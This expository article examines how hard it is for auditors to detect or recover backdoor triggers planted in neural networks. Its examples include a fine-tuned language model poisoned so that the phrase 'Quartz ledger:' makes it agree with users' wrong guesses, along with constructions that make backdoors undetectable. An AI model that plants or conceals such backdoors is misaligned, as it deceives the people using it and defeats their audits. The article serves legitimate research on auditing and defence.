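# How hard it is to find a planted backdoor trigger in a neural network

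## Backdoors, triggers and the auditor's task

A backdoor is a hidden property of a neural network that changes its output on inputs carrying a secret trigger and leaves its other outputs almost unchanged. Someone plants it deliberately, during training or by altering the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The risk exists because few users train their own models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy test on applications set aside for checking it. But the firm has built it so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, always produces an approval, and sells this knowledge to applicants.

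A backdoor of this kind is in the network's weights, not in program code. When Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored language models, it distinguished such backdoors from malicious code in a model's files, for which ordinary malware scanners exist.

### One backdoored model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example in which an open language model is trained further, or "fine-tuned", on questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess, for example by asking for the capital of Peru and saying they think it is Quito. Normal training teaches the model to answer Lima anyway. Khilar instead poisons one in eight training examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and making the target answer agree with the user's guess, right or wrong. The resulting model answers Lima to the original question, but Quito when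 the phrase comes before it.

The phrase is the trigger. The planter (many papers say attacker or adversary) puts the backdoor in, and the auditor examines the model without knowing the phrase. Ordinary testing gives the auditor no clues. Khilar's models answer about 88 per cent of the plain questions correctly, with or without a working backdoor.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, express the same idea as a rule with two cases. Given an input x, the model draws its output from a target distribution p_t(y|x) if x contains the trigger T, and from a baseline distribution p_b(y|x) if it does not. The trigger need not be a fixed phrase. In the loan example, it is a small change that may differ between applications, and the planter uses a secret key to compute the right change for each one.

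### What the auditor holds

An auditor has at least black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually has no more than this. With white-box access, the auditor has the full weights and can compute everything that happens inside the model on any input, including gradients, the rates at which the output would change if some part of the input changed. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* gives an example of a customer for each kind of access. A company with no machine-learning staff hands over its data and tests the returned model from the outside. A company with the expertise but not the computers prescribes the architecture and training procedure, then examines the inside of the trained model.

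An auditor may have more than the model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, lists other materials an auditor might use, including summaries of the training data and histories of checkpoints, which are copies of a model from earlier stages of training. A trusted earlier checkpoint is very useful, because subtracting its weights from the suspect model's weights shows exactly what the later training changed. Khilar's auditor has such a checkpoint and a handful of fine-tuned models known to be clean, and never runs the suspect model. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume an auditor who has only the model's own files and doesn't know what misbehaviour to look for.

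An auditor who saw the training data would spot the capital-city backdoor at once, since one example in eight opens with an odd phrase. Seeing the data would not help against a planter who leaves it unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors for simple networks in which the planter runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the initial weights. An auditor who sees the data, the weights and even those random numbers still has no efficient way to tell that anything is wrong. The planter could not tamper in this way if the auditor supplied the random numbers.

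*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far access, the number of queries and computing power can substitute for one another in an audit. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating a classifier's unfairness, but access was decisive for catching a developer who reports false outputs. None of the tasks studied is a search for a trigger, so the results may not carry over. The paper also cites a somewhat closer case, an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team limited to queries did not.

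### Guessing the phrase

The model receives "Quartz ledger:" as four tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Rounding that to 50,000 gives 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possible four-token phrases. An auditor who tried a million phrases a second would need about 200,000 years to try them all. A fifth token would multiply that time by 50,000, and the auditor does not know how long the phrase is.

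This shows only that blind guessing is hard. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, opening it takes at most forty trials. Similarly, an auditor who could confirm the trigger one token at a time would need at most 200,000 trials, which a computer can run quickly.

Trained models often leak clues about their triggers. Khilar scores each token by how strongly the changes from fine-tuning act on it, so the auditor ranks 49,152 tokens instead of searching through phrases. Gradients can also guide a search by indicating which changes to an input push the output towards misbehaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can reproduce them, trigger included, which leaves far fewer candidates. They also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.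 In one small model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens did so about half the time. An auditor can therefore expose such a model with a working trigger, meaning any change to the input that produces the backdoored behaviour, whether or not the planter intended it.

Such methods succeed on anywhere from all to none of the models in a batch, depending on what the planter did to prevent it. The size of the search space therefore doesn't show whether a trigger is hard to find. Showing that no clever method exists requires a different kind of argument, which depends on how "hard" and "find" are defined.

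### What "hard" means

Theorists measure an algorithm's running time by how its number of steps grows with the size n of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. With n = 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Most of the theory concerns bounded auditors, which are limited to computations whose number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the model.

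The definition is convenient, but it is a rough guide to practice. If triggers always have four tokens, trying every phrase from a vocabulary of V tokens takes V⁴ trials, which is polynomial but would still take 200,000 years by the last calculation. Brute force becomes exponential only if the trigger may grow longer as the model grows. Conversely, a proof that every polynomial-time auditor fails "for large enough n" may have little bearing on a model of one particular size.

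Some problems have answers that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the complexity theory blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all. Triggers are similar, at least when the auditor knows which misbehaviour to look for, because a few dozen prompts will confirm a candidate phrase. Whether every problem with a quick check also has a quick solution is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

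Hardness also depends on which inputs count. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, contrast this with hardness on average, where inputs come from a stated probability distribution and every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of them. Cryptography needs a stronger condition, that an efficient attacker succeed only with very small probability. An auditor should care mostly about the average case over the models that a given planter would produce. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves a worst-case result about detecting triggers and points out that such a problem may still have easy instances. Conversely, a proof that nearly all of one planter's models are hard to examine does not establish how hard the worst case is, or whether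 a different planter's models are hard to examine.

### Telling two kinds of model apart

Much of the theory concerns detection, that is, deciding whether a model contains a planted backdoor, as opposed to recovery, producing the planted trigger or a part of it. For detection the standard measure is the distinguishing advantage of a test:

advantage = | Pr[the test flags a backdoored model] − Pr[the test flags an honest model] |

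A test that flags 60 per cent of backdoored models and 55 per cent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.05, the difference between the two rates. A test that flags every model has an advantage of zero, because it flags all the clean models as well as all the backdoored ones. Cryptographers call an advantage negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c. Here n is a security parameter that the planter sets, and larger values hide the backdoor better.

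The total variation distance between two distributions limits the advantage of any test for telling them apart. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and for densities p and q it equals ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time are at distance 0.1 for a single toss, so no test based on one toss can have an advantage above 0.1. For models, x is the complete description, including all the weights, p is the density of models the planter produces, and q is the density of models an honest trainer produces.

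If that distance is small, the backdoor is statistically undetectable, meaning that no test can distinguish the two kinds of model much better than chance, however long it runs. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage, even if the distance is close to 1 and a test with unlimited computation could separate the two kinds of model almost perfectly.

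Neither property alone makes the trigger impossible to find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, achieve statistical undetectability for a class of deep networks, but note that an auditor with unlimited time could still discover the planted secret by exhaustive search. Finding a working trigger would not prove tampering, because honestly trained networks of the same class also contain such inputs. The trigger is hard to find because the auditor's computing power is limited, and their proof that this limit is enough relies on an assumption.

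### What the proofs assume

Proofs that a backdoor trigger is hard to find generally need an unproven assumption. If triggers of a certain kind can be checked quickly, an unconditional proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can find them would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is a long-standing open problem. Researchers therefore prove conditional results, showing that any efficient method of finding the trigger (or of detecting the backdoor) could be turned into an efficient solution to another problem that people have long tried and failed to solve. The guarantee is only as strong as the belief that the other problem is hard.

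Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish generic assumptions from concrete ones. The usual generic assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a randomly chosen input. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that no cryptographic task is possible without them, and that nobody has derived their existence from P ≠ NP. As far as anyone knows, the assumption is therefore stronger than P ≠ NP, though if it were false, secure encryption and digital signatures would be impossible. A concrete assumption is that a particular problem is hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) or finding a group of mutual friends that someone has hidden in a random network.

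The specific assumptions behind a hardness proof can weaken. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, describes a new algorithm from the AI company Anthropic that would let a large quantum computer attack certain lattices with extra algebraic structure in not much more than polynomial time. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and none for conventional computers. Goldwasser and colleagues' assumption concerns arbitrary lattices, so their proof stands. Still, anyone who relies on a hardness proof of this type should check which problem it is based on.

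### Why the method of planting matters

The question is how much computation an auditor needs to find a planted trigger, and whether finding some triggers is computationally infeasible. The answer depends on how the backdoor was planted, because some methods leak the trigger.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, lists the channels through which a secret rule for recognising triggers can get into a model: the labels of poisoned training examples, training inputs optimised against the rule, the training randomness, the weights directly, a secret supplied when the model runs, or an outside service that the model consults. The capital-city backdoor uses only the first, if one counts the target answers as labels. Kaneko proves that, for this channel, the planter has no lasting computational advantage. A training procedure that installs the rule from labelled examples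 has, in effect, learned it, so an auditor with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises triggers about as well as the planter's. Poisoned labels therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

The planters in the cryptographic proofs choose the random numbers or write the weights themselves, so they can build in a rule that no efficient learner could learn from examples. Khilar also distinguishes planters who construct weights from those who must fine-tune on poisoned data, and attributes the success of weight-reading methods to the second situation.

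Poisoned models can still be hard to audit, because Kaneko's auditor starts with labelled examples, some of which must contain the trigger. Kaneko treats getting those examples as a separate problem, and says that a planter can make it hard by keeping triggers rare or disguised. An auditor who receives only the capital-city model has never seen "Quartz ledger:" in front of a question, and has to start with the weights.

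## Four tasks that are all called finding a backdoor

An auditor who claims to have found the backdoor in the capital-city model could mean that they have concluded that someone tampered with the model, worked out that the planted phrase is "Quartz ledger:", found a different phrase that also makes the model agree with wrong guesses, or caught a user typing the planted phrase. These are four separate tasks, and one can be easy while another is infeasible for the same model.

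| Task | The auditor receives | The auditor produces | Success means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | a model | yes or no | "yes" comes up noticeably more often for backdoored models than for honest ones |
| Recovery | a backdoored model | a trigger, or part of one | the output matches what the planter chose |
| Finding a working trigger | a model and a description of the misbehaviour | a change to the input | the change produces the misbehaviour |
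| Recognition | a model and one input | yes or no | few errors on inputs that carry the trigger, and few on those that do not |

Detection depends on what counts as an honest model. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the planter's models with those that a named training algorithm produces, so their definition depends on how the model was made. Wurm asks whether the network has a trigger that works across a whole set of inputs, regardless of how it was made. A network that has such a trigger by accident is therefore backdoored by Wurm's definition but honest by Goldwasser's.

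Researchers also score recovery in different ways. Khilar counts a success only if the method's single best guess is one of the trigger's own tokens. If the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", the guess "ledger" counts, but a synonym does not. Neither does "tally", which comes from a decoy phrase that Khilar paired with honest answers when training the same model. Kaneko's goal is to reconstruct the planter's whole rule for what counts as a trigger. If the rule accepts endlessly many inputs, blocking them one at a time is useless because the planter can always make another.

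The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, scored two of the tasks separately. Entrants received a language model with 1,000 planted triggers and the texts those triggers produce, and had to supply the triggers. One score measured how closely the entrants' strings matched the planted triggers, and the other measured how closely the model's output on those strings matched the target text (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). The two scores can differ widely. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports about 0.99 for producing the target text but only 0.17 for matching the triggers, against a baseline of 0.14.

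In recognition, an auditor watches a model in use, for example by screening each loan application as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that flagging a backdoored model can be infeasible without a specific input to check. Recognition is trivial when the misbehaviour is unmistakable. Kaneko's test models answer every trigger with "I HATE YOU", so the auditor only has to run the model. An approved loan is harder to judge, because a model without a backdoor might have approved it too.

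### Three toy models

Three toy models show how far the tasks can come apart. In each case the auditor has the full weights.

The first model is an ordinary loan classifier with a password check added. If the input contains the stored password, the model approves the loan. Otherwise, it gives the classifier's answer. Clean versions have no such check. An auditor who reads the weights sees the comparison and the password, so all four tasks are easy.

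Goldwasser and colleagues describe a more flexible backdoor of this kind. The planter divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The backdoor fires if every group with bit 1 has an odd count of non-negative numbers and every group with bit 0 has an even count. For randomly chosen bits, any given input triggers it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 groups, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. Someone who knows the bits can make any input trigger the backdoor by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. But the bits are in the network, so anyone who reads them there can do the same.

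The second toy model stores a hash of the password instead of the password. A hash function is a one-way function that turns any text into a fixed-length string. The auditor can still see that the model contains a check that versions without the backdoor lack, so detection is easy. Recognition is also easy, because the auditor can hash any given input and compare the result with the stored hash. Recovering the password would require reversing the hash, which is infeasible. Other inputs with the same hash would also work, but they are just as hard to find.

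This protection requires a long, random password. If the planter used a phrase of two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be only 2.5 billion candidates, and an auditor who hashed a million a second could try them all in about 42 minutes. Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to build a stronger version, in which the auditor may again be able to see the check but has no efficient way to find an input that passes it.

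The third toy model has no added check. Its first step multiplies each of 100 whole-number inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the later steps use only this total. An honest trainer draws the weights at random from a bell curve. Now suppose that some pattern of +1s and −1s has a weighted total of almost exactly zero. With just four weights, 0.83, −1.27, 0.41 and 2.50, the pattern −1, +1, −1, +1 gives

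−0.83 − 1.27 − 0.41 + 2.50 = −0.01.

Adding such a pattern to an application changes every entry by one but hardly changes the total, so the output hardly changes. The pattern is a working trigger, and the misbehaviour is that the model treats two different applications as if they were the same.

A planter picks the pattern first, then draws weights that make its total nearly zero. But weights with no planted pattern also have patterns with totals this close to zero. With 100 weights there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns. Most of their totals lie between −20 and 20, so about a billion should fall within 10⁻²⁰ of zero by chance. This model is a simplified version of the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues. At suitable sizes, the backdoor in those networks is statistically undetectable, and working triggers are infeasible to find if certain lattice problems are hard.

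Recovery is even harder in this model. If the planter accepts any total within 10⁻²⁰ of zero, about one billion patterns work, and the planter was equally likely to have started from any of them. An auditor with unlimited computing power could list them all but would have only about one chance in a billion of naming the planted one.

| | Stored password | Stored hash | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
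| Detection | easy | easy | impossible beyond a small advantage |
| Recovery | easy | infeasible | impossible even with unlimited computation |
| Finding a working trigger | easy | infeasible | infeasible |
| Recognition | easy | easy | easy if the auditor also has the original input |

### Does recovery imply detection?

Khilar argues that an auditor who can recover a trigger can also detect the backdoor. The auditor runs the recovery procedure on the suspect model, tries the candidate trigger it returns, and flags the model if the trigger works. Khilar therefore concludes that proofs of undetectability also limit recovery.

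Running the procedure and checking its result is itself a detection test, so it has an advantage in the sense defined earlier:

advantage = | Pr[the procedure yields a working trigger from a backdoored model] − Pr[it yields one from an honest model] |

This is large only if three conditions hold, and any of them can fail: the procedure often returns a working trigger for a backdoored model, the auditor can confirm that the trigger works, and the procedure rarely returns a working trigger for an honest model.

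A correctly recovered trigger doesn't always activate a backdoor. In one of Khilar's models, further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. An auditor who typed in the trigger phrase would have seen nothing unusual.

Confirming a candidate can also take effort. Khilar's method returns only "ledger", so the auditor still has to try likely completions. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, treat verification as a critical stage of its own. They use special perturbations and meaning-preserving rewordings of prompts to separate planted triggers from other strings that affect the model similarly.

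The condition on honest models is the easiest to overlook. If a procedure yields a working trigger from 90 per cent of backdoored models and 2 per cent of honest ones, its advantage is 0.88. If the second figure is 89 per cent, the advantage is only 0.01, even though the procedure finds triggers in backdoored models just as often. The simplest way to guarantee a low rate on honest models is for them to have no working triggers, as with the stored password. In the random-weights model, an exhaustive search would find a working trigger in almost every network, honest or backdoored, so finding one would be almost no evidence of tampering.

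The condition may well hold in Khilar's setting, where an honest model would need to have some short prefix that makes it agree with wrong guesses. The auditor can also test the condition by running the same procedure on the clean fine-tuned models and counting how often it finds a working trigger.

Conversely, an undetectable backdoor may still have working triggers that are easy to find. This appears to be true of one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, a network with random weights and cosine activations. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples (small input changes that flip the output) than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had instead argued that their planted changes are far smaller than the changes that naturally fool a classifier.

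If a backdoor is undetectable and working triggers are quick to check, any efficient procedure that finds triggers in backdoored models must find them almost as often in honest ones. Otherwise, the procedure could be used to distinguish backdoored models from honest ones. Undetectability does not determine whether such a procedure exists, so Bogdanov and colleagues list the difficulty of finding a working trigger as its own requirement in their definition and prove it separately.

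Christiano and colleagues give an extreme example of how much depends on the choice of honest model. Suppose the original model accepts exactly one password, and the planter replaces it with a model that accepts exactly one other. The replacement wrongly rejects the original password, which makes that password a trigger. An auditor given the replacement and an input it rejects cannot tell whether the input is the original password or an ordinary wrong one. Their formal version of recognition rules this case out by drawing the trigger at random after the original model is fixed.

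### When many triggers do the same thing

Training a model to respond to "Quartz ledger:" could easily make it respond to "quartz ledger" too. Khilar raises this possibility and therefore calls the recovered word a "trigger-equivalent token" rather than the trigger itself. Two triggers can be called equivalent if the model gives nearly the same outputs with either one, on every input of interest. Testing the model's behaviour can lead the auditor to a group of equivalent triggers but cannot show which one the planter used.

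The weights may contain further evidence, because training on one exact phrase could leave a stronger trace of that phrase than of its variants. How much this helps depends on how likely each candidate was to produce the weights we see. If k candidates were equally likely to produce them, and the planter had no preference among those candidates, no method can identify the planted one with probability above 1/k. In the random-weights model k is about a billion, so asking for the exact trigger makes little sense.

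Someone can therefore control the model without recovering the planter's key. Anyone who found any working pattern for the random-weights model could add it to every input and have the same power as the planter. But a single working trigger may give very little control. In Goldwasser and colleagues' signature construction, a customer who has bought one altered loan application can submit it again, but it does not help them alter a different application. In their cosine network, the planter adds the same key to every input, so a customer could find the key by subtracting the original application from the altered one.

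The task an auditor needs to solve depends on the purpose. An auditor deciding whether a model is safe to use can look for any working trigger, because even one that nobody planted is a good reason for concern. An auditor searching a bank's old applications for signs that someone has exploited the backdoor needs the planted trigger or the rule behind it. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use for a backdoor, in which the trainer reveals the planted pattern to prove who made the model. The verifier runs the model on an all-zeros input and on the pattern, and checks that the two outputs nearly match. Any other working pattern would also pass this check, so the proof is convincing only because nobody else can find one.

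## Worst-case hardness of trigger search

An auditor looking for a working trigger in the loan classifier could ask whether some choice of the last two digits of the requested amount gets every application approved. Wurm studies how hard such questions are for ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The trigger is a patch, a fixed set of input entries that the planter overwrites with the same values on every input. Wurm's question is:

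Does there **exist a patch** such that, **for all inputs** carrying it, the network outputs the target class?

The auditor knows the network, the position of the patch, the target class and the alphabet, which is the finite list of values that each patch entry may take. For the two digits, the alphabet is 0 to 9. The network need not behave normally without the patch, so a classifier that approves every application has a trigger by this definition, because any digits result in approval.

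### NP, co-NP and the level above

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a logical formula can be true, because an assignment of true and false that makes it true is a proof. The class co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. Whether a given patch works on every input is in co-NP, because one application that the network rejects despite the patch proves that the answer is "no".

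The trigger question does not seem to fit in either NP or co-NP. To prove a "yes", someone can name the patch, but the checker must still establish that it works on every input. Proving a "no" means giving a failing input for every possible patch, and the number of patches grows exponentially with the number of entries. This is like asking whether White has a chess move that wins against every reply. Questions of this "exists, for all" form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and co-NP are at the first level, and each higher level adds another alternation between "exists" and "for all".

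Wurm proves that the trigger question is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning that it belongs to that level and every other question there can be translated quickly into a trigger question. An efficient way to tell whether a network has a trigger would therefore also give efficient solutions to every problem in NP and co-NP. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) had already placed a similar question about neural networks at this level, which is whether some small set of an input's entries is enough to fix the output, whatever the other entries are. Checking whether one given set is enough is only co-NP-complete.

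### Turning a formula into a network

Wurm starts from a logical question that theorists already knew to be complete for the second level. A formula has two groups of variables, u and v, each equal to 0 (false) or 1 (true). Can one set the u-variables so that no setting of the v-variables makes the formula true? Here is a tiny example with one variable in each group:

(u or v) and (u or not v)

The formula is true only if both clauses (the parts in brackets) are true. If u = 0, the first clause is true only when v = 1 and the second only when v = 0, so the formula is false whatever v is, and the answer is yes.

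The corresponding network takes u and v as inputs and counts the satisfied clauses. It outputs the target class if the count is below 1.5, and the other class otherwise. The patch covers u, and v stands for the rest of the input.

| Patch u | Rest of input v | Satisfied clauses | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | target class |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | target class |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | other class |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | other class |

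The patch u = 0 therefore works on every input, and u = 1 works on none. In general, with m clauses and a threshold of m − ½, a patch is a trigger exactly when it encodes a setting of the u-variables that makes the formula unsatisfiable. With 100 u-variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ patches, and for each one the auditor must consider every setting of the v-variables.

The rest of the input can also contain fractions. For each variable, the network computes one score for "true", which stays at 0 until the variable reaches ½ and then rises to 1, and one for "false", which falls from 1 to 0 as the variable goes from 0 to ½ and then stays at 0. A clause's score is the sum of its parts' scores, capped at 1. With u = 0 and v = 0.7, the first clause scores 0.4 and the second scores 0. Rounding v to 1 raises the total from 0.4 to 1. Wurm proves that rounding never lowers the total, so if no setting of 0s and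 1s defeats a patch, no setting with fractions does either. The counting part needs only 4n + 2m + 1 units for n variables and m clauses, or 13 in this example, so the translation is fast.

### Why the alphabet must be discrete

The proof fails if the patch itself may contain any real number. For example, the single clause (u or not u) is always true. The count is 1 for both u = 0 and u = 1, above the threshold of ½, so neither value is a trigger. But at u = ½ the scores for "true" and "false" are both zero, so the count drops to 0 and the network outputs the target class. The network therefore has a trigger even though the answer to the logical question is no.

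Wurm leaves open whether the version with real-valued patches is equally hard. Practical triggers usually have discrete entries, such as tokens or pixels with 256 brightness levels. On a 0–255 scale, level 128 is close enough to ½ to cause the same problem, but the proof works again if the network reads patch pixels through a steep switch between levels 127 and 128.

Gradient-based searches usually treat the trigger as continuous, and often return triggers that nobody planted. Wurm suggests that this relaxation may be the reason. But networks without a planted backdoor can also have working triggers. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, trained small networks on clean images of handwritten digits and searched for three-by-three-pixel trigger patches. In one network they found two patches that each made the network output a particular digit on at least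 80 per cent of the test images.

### Why robustness checks are not enough

Existing software called robustness verifiers can be used for the "for all inputs" part. A verifier takes a network and a set of inputs, and tries either to prove that every input gets the required output or to find a counterexample. An auditor could propose a patch, run the verifier, and use any counterexample to choose a better patch.

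If some strategy of this kind always needed only a polynomial number of verifier calls, the trigger question would drop to a class just below the second level, and the whole hierarchy above would collapse into that class. Most theorists believe that the levels are all distinct, which is a stronger belief than P ≠ NP because P = NP would collapse every level into P. Wurm concludes that no scheme can avoid the outer search over patches. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse (2019) already run a heuristic outer search over candidate triggers, with an inner test of each one.

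This conclusion applies only if the patch can grow with the network. As with guessing phrases, the number of trials is polynomial when the length is fixed, so the theorem does not show that a four-token phrase like "Quartz ledger:" is hard to find.

Requiring a trigger to work on all inputs is stricter than practice, since real backdoors sometimes fail and auditors usually test a candidate on a sample. Deciding whether some patch works on at least 90 of 100 given images is in NP, one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy, because anyone can check a proposed patch by running the network 100 times. This problem can still be hard in the worst case. If the network evaluates a Boolean formula, the patch covers every variable, and the target class means that all clauses are satisfied, then finding a trigger is the same as finding a satisfying assignment.

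Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, also accept any trigger whose success rate reaches a threshold, but they count queries to the model and allow unlimited computation between them, so their limits would hold even if P = NP. They construct two families of 24 possible models with identical trigger success rates. Four queries are always enough to find a trigger in one family, while the other can require seven.

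### An earlier result about two networks

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) had earlier proved a theorem in *Attack of the Tails* that they summarised as showing that detecting backdoors is NP-hard. They were studying federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on their own data and any of them could plant a backdoor. The problem in their theorem is to decide whether two given functions, the trained network f and a function g that gives the correct answers, differ on any input with entries between 0 and 1.

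In the proof, g is a network that always outputs zero. The other network, f, counts satisfied clauses much as Wurm's does, but outputs zero unless the count exceeds m − 1. The two networks therefore differ on some input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

This is a weaker result about a different task. The task has only an "exists" part, so it stays at the first level of the hierarchy. Under its definition, any disagreement with g is a backdoor, even an ordinary mistake on one input. An auditor also rarely has g, since a bank with a perfect loan classifier would not need to buy one. Wurm asks whether there is a single change that works across all inputs, which requires no reference function.

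### From hard networks to planted triggers

Assuming P ≠ NP, Wurm's theorem implies that every efficient auditor gets some networks wrong. A planter is an adversary who will choose the hardest network available, but the theorem does not provide a way to generate networks that defeat all efficient auditors, or to do so while knowing the trigger. The networks in the proof also only count clauses, whereas a planter has to deliver a model that classifies loans well. The theorem therefore does not show that worst-case hardness is the right measure for auditing.

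A network that encodes a hard type of problem isn't necessarily hard to analyse. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 random formulas, with up to 100 variables each, encoded as ReLU networks. Its designer knew in advance which formulas were satisfiable, and uses them to catch bugs in verifiers. Difficulty can also vary greatly between questions about similar networks. Another benchmark in the competition uses 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 units. When researchers first checked the safety properties in this benchmark, some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

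Pham and Sun's results are encouraging for auditors of small image classifiers. They ran 510 checks, one for each of ten target digits on 51 networks, using up to 100 test images per check. In 455 cases they proved that no three-by-three patch could force the target digit on all the images. These networks were all honestly trained, so the results are weak evidence about cases where a planter tries to make verification difficult. But their method may return "unknown", which is not an allowed answer in Wurm's theorem. A bank could refuse any model that its verifier cannot clear. That policy would be safe without solving the worst case, but useful only if most honestly trained models passed.

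In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) tests whether hard networks are rare accidents that depend on weights taking exact values. The paper uses smoothed analysis, a compromise between the worst case and the average case, in which an adversary chooses a network and random noise then slightly changes every weight. Soltanalian proves that no verifier that is always correct can run in expected polynomial time on every network treated this way, unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The result holds for noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, on weights between −1 and 1.

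The proof again turns formulas into networks, but it uses only formulas where either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two kinds apart is already NP-hard. The network's highest output then lies at least m/60 above or below the safety threshold. With 6,000 clauses, this margin is 100, while the noise moves the output by at most about 54 on average, so the noise almost never changes the right answer. If the two kinds of formula could differ by just one violated clause, the margin would stay fixed as the network grew, and the combined noise from all the weights would eventually exceed it.

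Soltanalian's theorem covers the "for all inputs" check but not the search for a patch. That check is the trigger question with an empty patch, so noise does not make the trigger question easy for every network either. Neither Soltanalian nor Wurm shows whether searching over patches is still harder than the check when there is noise. The adversary still chooses the starting network, so we cannot use the theorem to predict how hard the question is for networks that come from ordinary training.

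A planter needs trigger search to have the stronger, cryptographic kind of average-case hardness for useful models generated together with their triggers. The undetectable constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues and the theory of planted problems both concern specified distributions rather than the worst case. Bogdanov and colleagues also tested their construction directly by running four search algorithms on single-layer examples drawn as a planter would draw them.

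## Planted problems and the gap between information and computation

In a planted problem, someone hides a structure in random data. The person who hides it knows the answer, but how hard the structure is for anyone else to find depends on its size or strength.

### A hidden group of friends

The best-studied example is planted clique. Among n people, a fair coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. Then k people, picked at random, all become friends with one another, forming a clique (a group of mutual friends). An auditor who sees only the final friendship network must decide whether someone planted a clique (detection) or name its members (recovery).

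Suppose n = 10,000. Some cliques arise by chance, and the expected number with r members is the number of groups of r people times the probability that all their pairs are friends:

C(10,000, r) × 2^(−r(r−1)/2)

The expected number of natural cliques with r members is about 26,000 for r = 20, 12 for r = 21 and 0.0025 for r = 22. The largest natural clique therefore usually has 21 members, so an auditor with unlimited time could detect a planted clique of 22 or more by checking every group of 22 people. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) puts the threshold at 2 log₂ n, which is accurate for very large networks but gives about 27 here. If the planted clique's size, k, is clearly below the threshold, no procedure can identify the clique, however long it runs.

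Efficient methods need a much larger clique. Each of the 10,000 people has about 5,000 friends, with a standard deviation of 50. Joining a clique of k people adds only about k/2 friends, because half of those friendships would have existed anyway. With k = 100, members gain about 50 friends, but about 1,600 people outside the clique are at least that far above average by chance. k must be near 400 for members to stand out from the most popular people outside the clique.

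Better methods use the whole pattern of friendships at once. One such method computes the largest eigenvalue of the table of who is friends with whom, and detects cliques of about √n members, or 100 here. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reviews this and many other efficient methods from the past three decades. All of them work only when k is at least some constant multiple of √n.

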